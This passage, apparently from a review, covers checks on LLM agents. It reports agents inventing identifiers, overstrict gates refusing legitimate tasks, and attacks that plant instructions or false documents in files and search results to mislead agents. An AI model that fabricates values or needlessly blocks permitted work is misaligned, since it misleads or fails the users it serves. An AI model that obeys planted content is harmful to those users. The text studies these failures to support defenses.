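Sah and colleagues propose, but did not test, a gate that accepts an identifier only if an earlier tool result contains it. If it checked only account numbers, the gate by itself would miss the John Doe case, where a tool had returned the account number but the agent had invented the name and postal code. A stricter rule would require those details to match something the customer said. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a research assistant that works this way, flagging any identifier that appears in neither the user's input nor an earlier tool result. Invented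 values are common enough to justify such a rule. Liu and colleagues found that ToolGate rejected 8.4% of all tool calls in testing because they contained invented values.

Tracing values to their source also protects against planted instructions, but it can block legitimate work. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, tested a gate in a simulated bank where attackers hide instructions in files and messages. The gate allowed payments only to recipients whom the user had named or paid before. With the gate, the attack success rate fell from 46.5% to zero. The task completion rate without attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70.8%, though with only 16 tasks this drop could be chance. In one task, the user asked the agent to pay a bill, but the gate refused because the account number appeared only in the bill, where an attacker could have changed it.

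### Do stronger models do better?

The verifier tax may not apply to frontier models. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, rates the certainty of the finding as "Very Low" because nobody has replicated it. Tests on stronger models have had better results, although they also used different checks.

*Reason Less, Verify More* added four coded gates to the simulated airline. Before a write, the gates read the booking and check it against the airline's rules. If they block the write, they return a reason to the agent. GPT-5.2 completed 61.2% of tasks without the gates and 71.6% with them. On the 18 tasks where a gate blocked something, its success rate rose from 33.3% to 66.7%. The much weaker GPT-4o-mini also improved, from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the gain was almost the same in a second set of runs.

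The GPT-5.2 result comes from five attempts per task and has not been replicated. GPT-5.2 also did worse than before on three tasks where the gates blocked actions, apparently because of the gates. But the gain for GPT-4o-mini suggests that the type of check matters as well as the model's strength. A coded gate reads the actual booking, while the verifier in Sah and colleagues' study was the same small model that had proposed the action.

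*GuardianAgentBench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested checks on six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro. The checks looked for invalid inputs, skipped tools and redundant calls, and sent the agent feedback so that it could try again. They turned 19.9% of failures into successes, with a false positive rate of 0.5%. Looking for skipped tools made sense because more than half of the stronger models' failures came from leaving out a required tool call.

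### False refusals and delay

Gates written by the same people from the same policy can range from very accurate to nearly useless. *Reason Less, Verify More* evaluated five gates, counting a block as mistaken if the correct solution included the blocked action.

| Gate | Blocks | Mistaken blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Is the booking eligible for cancellation? | 161 | 0 |
| Has the agent read the record first? | 90 | 20 |
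| Does the baggage change follow the rules? | 42 | 40 |
| Does the change respect the limits on basic economy tickets? | 18 | 3 |
| Does the number of passengers stay the same? | 9 | 0 |

Removing the cancellation gate lowered task success, while removing any other gate raised it by 3 to 6 points. This was true even of the passenger gate, which made no mistakes. Some of these differences may be due to chance, but they show why a company should test each gate separately.

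Rules that a model writes can fail more severely. Yu and colleagues had a model turn written policies into gates. One gate blocked every tool, including those used to verify the customer, until the agent had verified the customer, so no conversation could start. Another blocked 95.9% of the calls it covered in runs that had succeeded without it. A program that inspected the rules caught the first kind of mistake, and replaying the gates on old conversations caught the second without any new model calls.

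A gate that is too strict can also block legitimate work. In one of Sankar and colleagues' tests, agents were allowed to read records but not change them. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, mainly because many of those tasks required changing records.

Gates written in code add almost no delay, and Yu and colleagues' gate takes only microseconds. When they rebuilt an earlier design, in which a model reads the whole conversation before each write, conversations took 74% longer on average. BlackSwan costs about nine times as much as immediate execution. Checking can also make results worse. One small model completed fewer tasks with ACCORD than without it.

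A "verified" label might also lead people to read an answer less carefully. These experiments used simulated users or none at all, so they don't measure that effect, which could cancel the benefit of checking. Suppose 100 answers are wrong and readers catch 60 of them, leaving 40 unnoticed. If a check reduces the number of wrong answers to 50 but readers who trust the label catch only 10, 40 still go unnoticed.

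### When documents replace "I don't know"

A lookup can cause an error if it returns material on the right subject that doesn't answer the question. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, define context as sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite answer. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of a question about which laboratory's Room 404 supposedly gave the "page not found" error its name. A passage that explains what the error means is relevant, but only one that names the laboratory is sufficient.

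Adding retrieved documents made the models of the time less willing to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's barely changed. Many of the new answers were correct. But Google's small Gemma model answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without documents and 66.1% wrongly when the documents were insufficient. Some of that increase may come from harder questions, since a search is more likely to return insufficient documents for those.

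The models were still right on 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient context, because they could often fill the gap from memory or make a good guess. Refusing to answer all such questions would lose these correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined a sufficiency check with the model's own confidence, which raised accuracy on the questions the model answered by 2% to 10%.

In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested search on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, such as who won the 2030 World Cup or how many eggs tigers lay. Search raised accuracy on the answerable questions by 13.3 points and lowered abstention on the unanswerable ones by 7.0 points. If failing to answer correctly and failing to abstain are equally bad, search improves the overall result as long as fewer than about two thirds of the questions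 are unanswerable, which is probably the case in ordinary use.

The harm depends on what the search finds. When every relevant document seemed to support an answer to an unanswerable question, models abstained only 16% to 20% of the time. When every relevant document indicated that the question had no answer, they abstained at least 89% of the time. Documents of the second kind are rare because people seldom write down obvious facts, such as that tigers don't lay eggs.

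### Needless searching

Search is needless when the model already knows the answer or when no answer exists. To measure the waste, Xie and colleagues calculated a cost per correct response:

cost = (tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × searches) / correct responses.

The weights roughly reflect commercial prices. An abstention counts as correct if the question has no answer. Letting models search doubled the average cost, from 382 to 765. OpenAI's o4-mini gained most from its first search and nothing after about seven, but its costs kept rising up to the limit of 19. Raising its reasoning effort from low to high nearly tripled the cost and left overall accuracy almost unchanged, at 60.4% and 60.0%. The cost was 3.6 times as high with a noisy collection of web pages as with up-to-date Wikipedia, because models kept searching.

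Simple instructions reduced the problem. The table gives averages for six models that could search, with the first two columns of results in percent.

| Instructions | Answerable questions, correct | Unanswerable questions, declined | Cost per correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.4 | 50.2 | 733 |
| Say that declining is acceptable | 69.9 | 60.2 | 555 |
| Give examples of declining | 69.6 | 63.4 | 584 |
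| Ask first whether the question has an answer | 69.9 | 61.5 | 664 |

Each version improved abstention by at least 10 points and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. But the models are older, and newer ones may need less help. Prompts also do not always work. *MuninAI* describes two prompts that failed to stop an agent from overusing tools, after which its developers set a software limit of 30 tool calls per answer.

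### Misleading and false documents

Accurate documents can mislead a model if they answer a slightly different question from the one asked. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Grounding*, added such documents to the collections that search agents used. Accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average and up to 17.3, and in every test some agents answered the slightly different question instead.

False documents do more damage. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, wrote documents that supported a false conclusion on each of 100 research tasks and inserted them into the search results of two open-source research agents. No report endorsed the false conclusion when these documents were absent, but 54.7% did when the results included one. Adding more made little difference.

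False documents misled the agents more often when they looked like research papers (61.0% of reports) than when they were written as social media posts (37.5%). Timing had a larger effect, with false documents misleading the agents in 40.5% of reports when they appeared at the start of the research and 85.5% when they appeared just before the final writing. Later searches can turn up evidence against a false claim found early, so an unchecked last-minute lookup is riskier than an early one.

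Google's Gemini Deep Research also endorsed false conclusions, in 27% of its reports when given one false document and 54% when given three. Zhu and colleagues had to supply the documents as files, which the system may treat as more reliable than web pages.

Extra verification reduced errors but did not eliminate them. With three false documents in the collection it searched, one of the open-source agents endorsed the false conclusion in 60% to 76% of reports, depending on its model. Telling it to confirm important claims with independent sources lowered this to between 37% and 57%. Having a second agent check the finished report lowered it to between 20% and 58%. The second agent searched the same collection, so it could find the false documents again and treat them as confirmation. Such a check works better if it uses different sources.

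These figures show what happens once an agent encounters a convincing false document, not how often it will encounter one. *SafeSearch* (2025) gives a rough idea of how common poor sources are. It collected 8,933 websites from the top ten Google results for a range of queries, and a model judged 4.3% of them to be probable content farms, which publish shallow articles to attract search traffic. Much of what these sites publish may still be true.

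### When is a check worth its cost?

A check is worthwhile when the loss it is expected to prevent exceeds the cost of running it plus the cost of its false refusals. As before, let p be the share of proposed actions that are wrong, r the catch rate and f the false-refusal rate. Let L be the loss from a wrong action, c the cost of one check and D the cost of refusing a correct action. The agent should check if

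p · r · L > c + (1 − p) · f · D.

If stopping a wrong action still leaves work for someone, such as a call to the customer, that cost should come off L.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent gets 5% of its actions wrong. Each check costs 5 cents, and checking catches 90% of the errors but also blocks 5% of the correct actions. The agent files emails into folders, which anyone can undo, and sends $1,000 refunds, which the company cannot recover if they go to the wrong person.

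| | Filing an email | Sending a refund |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a wrong action (L) | $0.20 | $1,000 |
| Cost of a false refusal (D) | $0.10 | $8 |
| Expected loss prevented per action | $0.009 | $45 |
| Cost of the check and false refusals per action | $0.055 | $0.43 |

Checking the emails costs about six times as much as it saves, while checking the refunds saves about a hundred times what it costs.

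For a coded gate, c is close to zero, so the choice depends almost entirely on false refusals. The airline's baggage gate made 40 false refusals and 2 correct ones, so it would be worth keeping only if one baggage error did more harm than 20 false refusals. The cancellation gate made no false refusals, so it would be worth keeping even if a wrong cancellation did little harm.

Companies often don't know their agents' error rates. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) describes a default for agents that operate a computer. The system checks actions that could change something outside the program and skips the check for those that only read information. When in doubt, it checks, because an unnecessary check usually adds only one model call.

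With the numbers above, the formula implies that checking emails would be worthwhile only if the agent misfiled at least about 30% of them, while checking refunds would be worthwhile even if only one in 2,000 was wrong.
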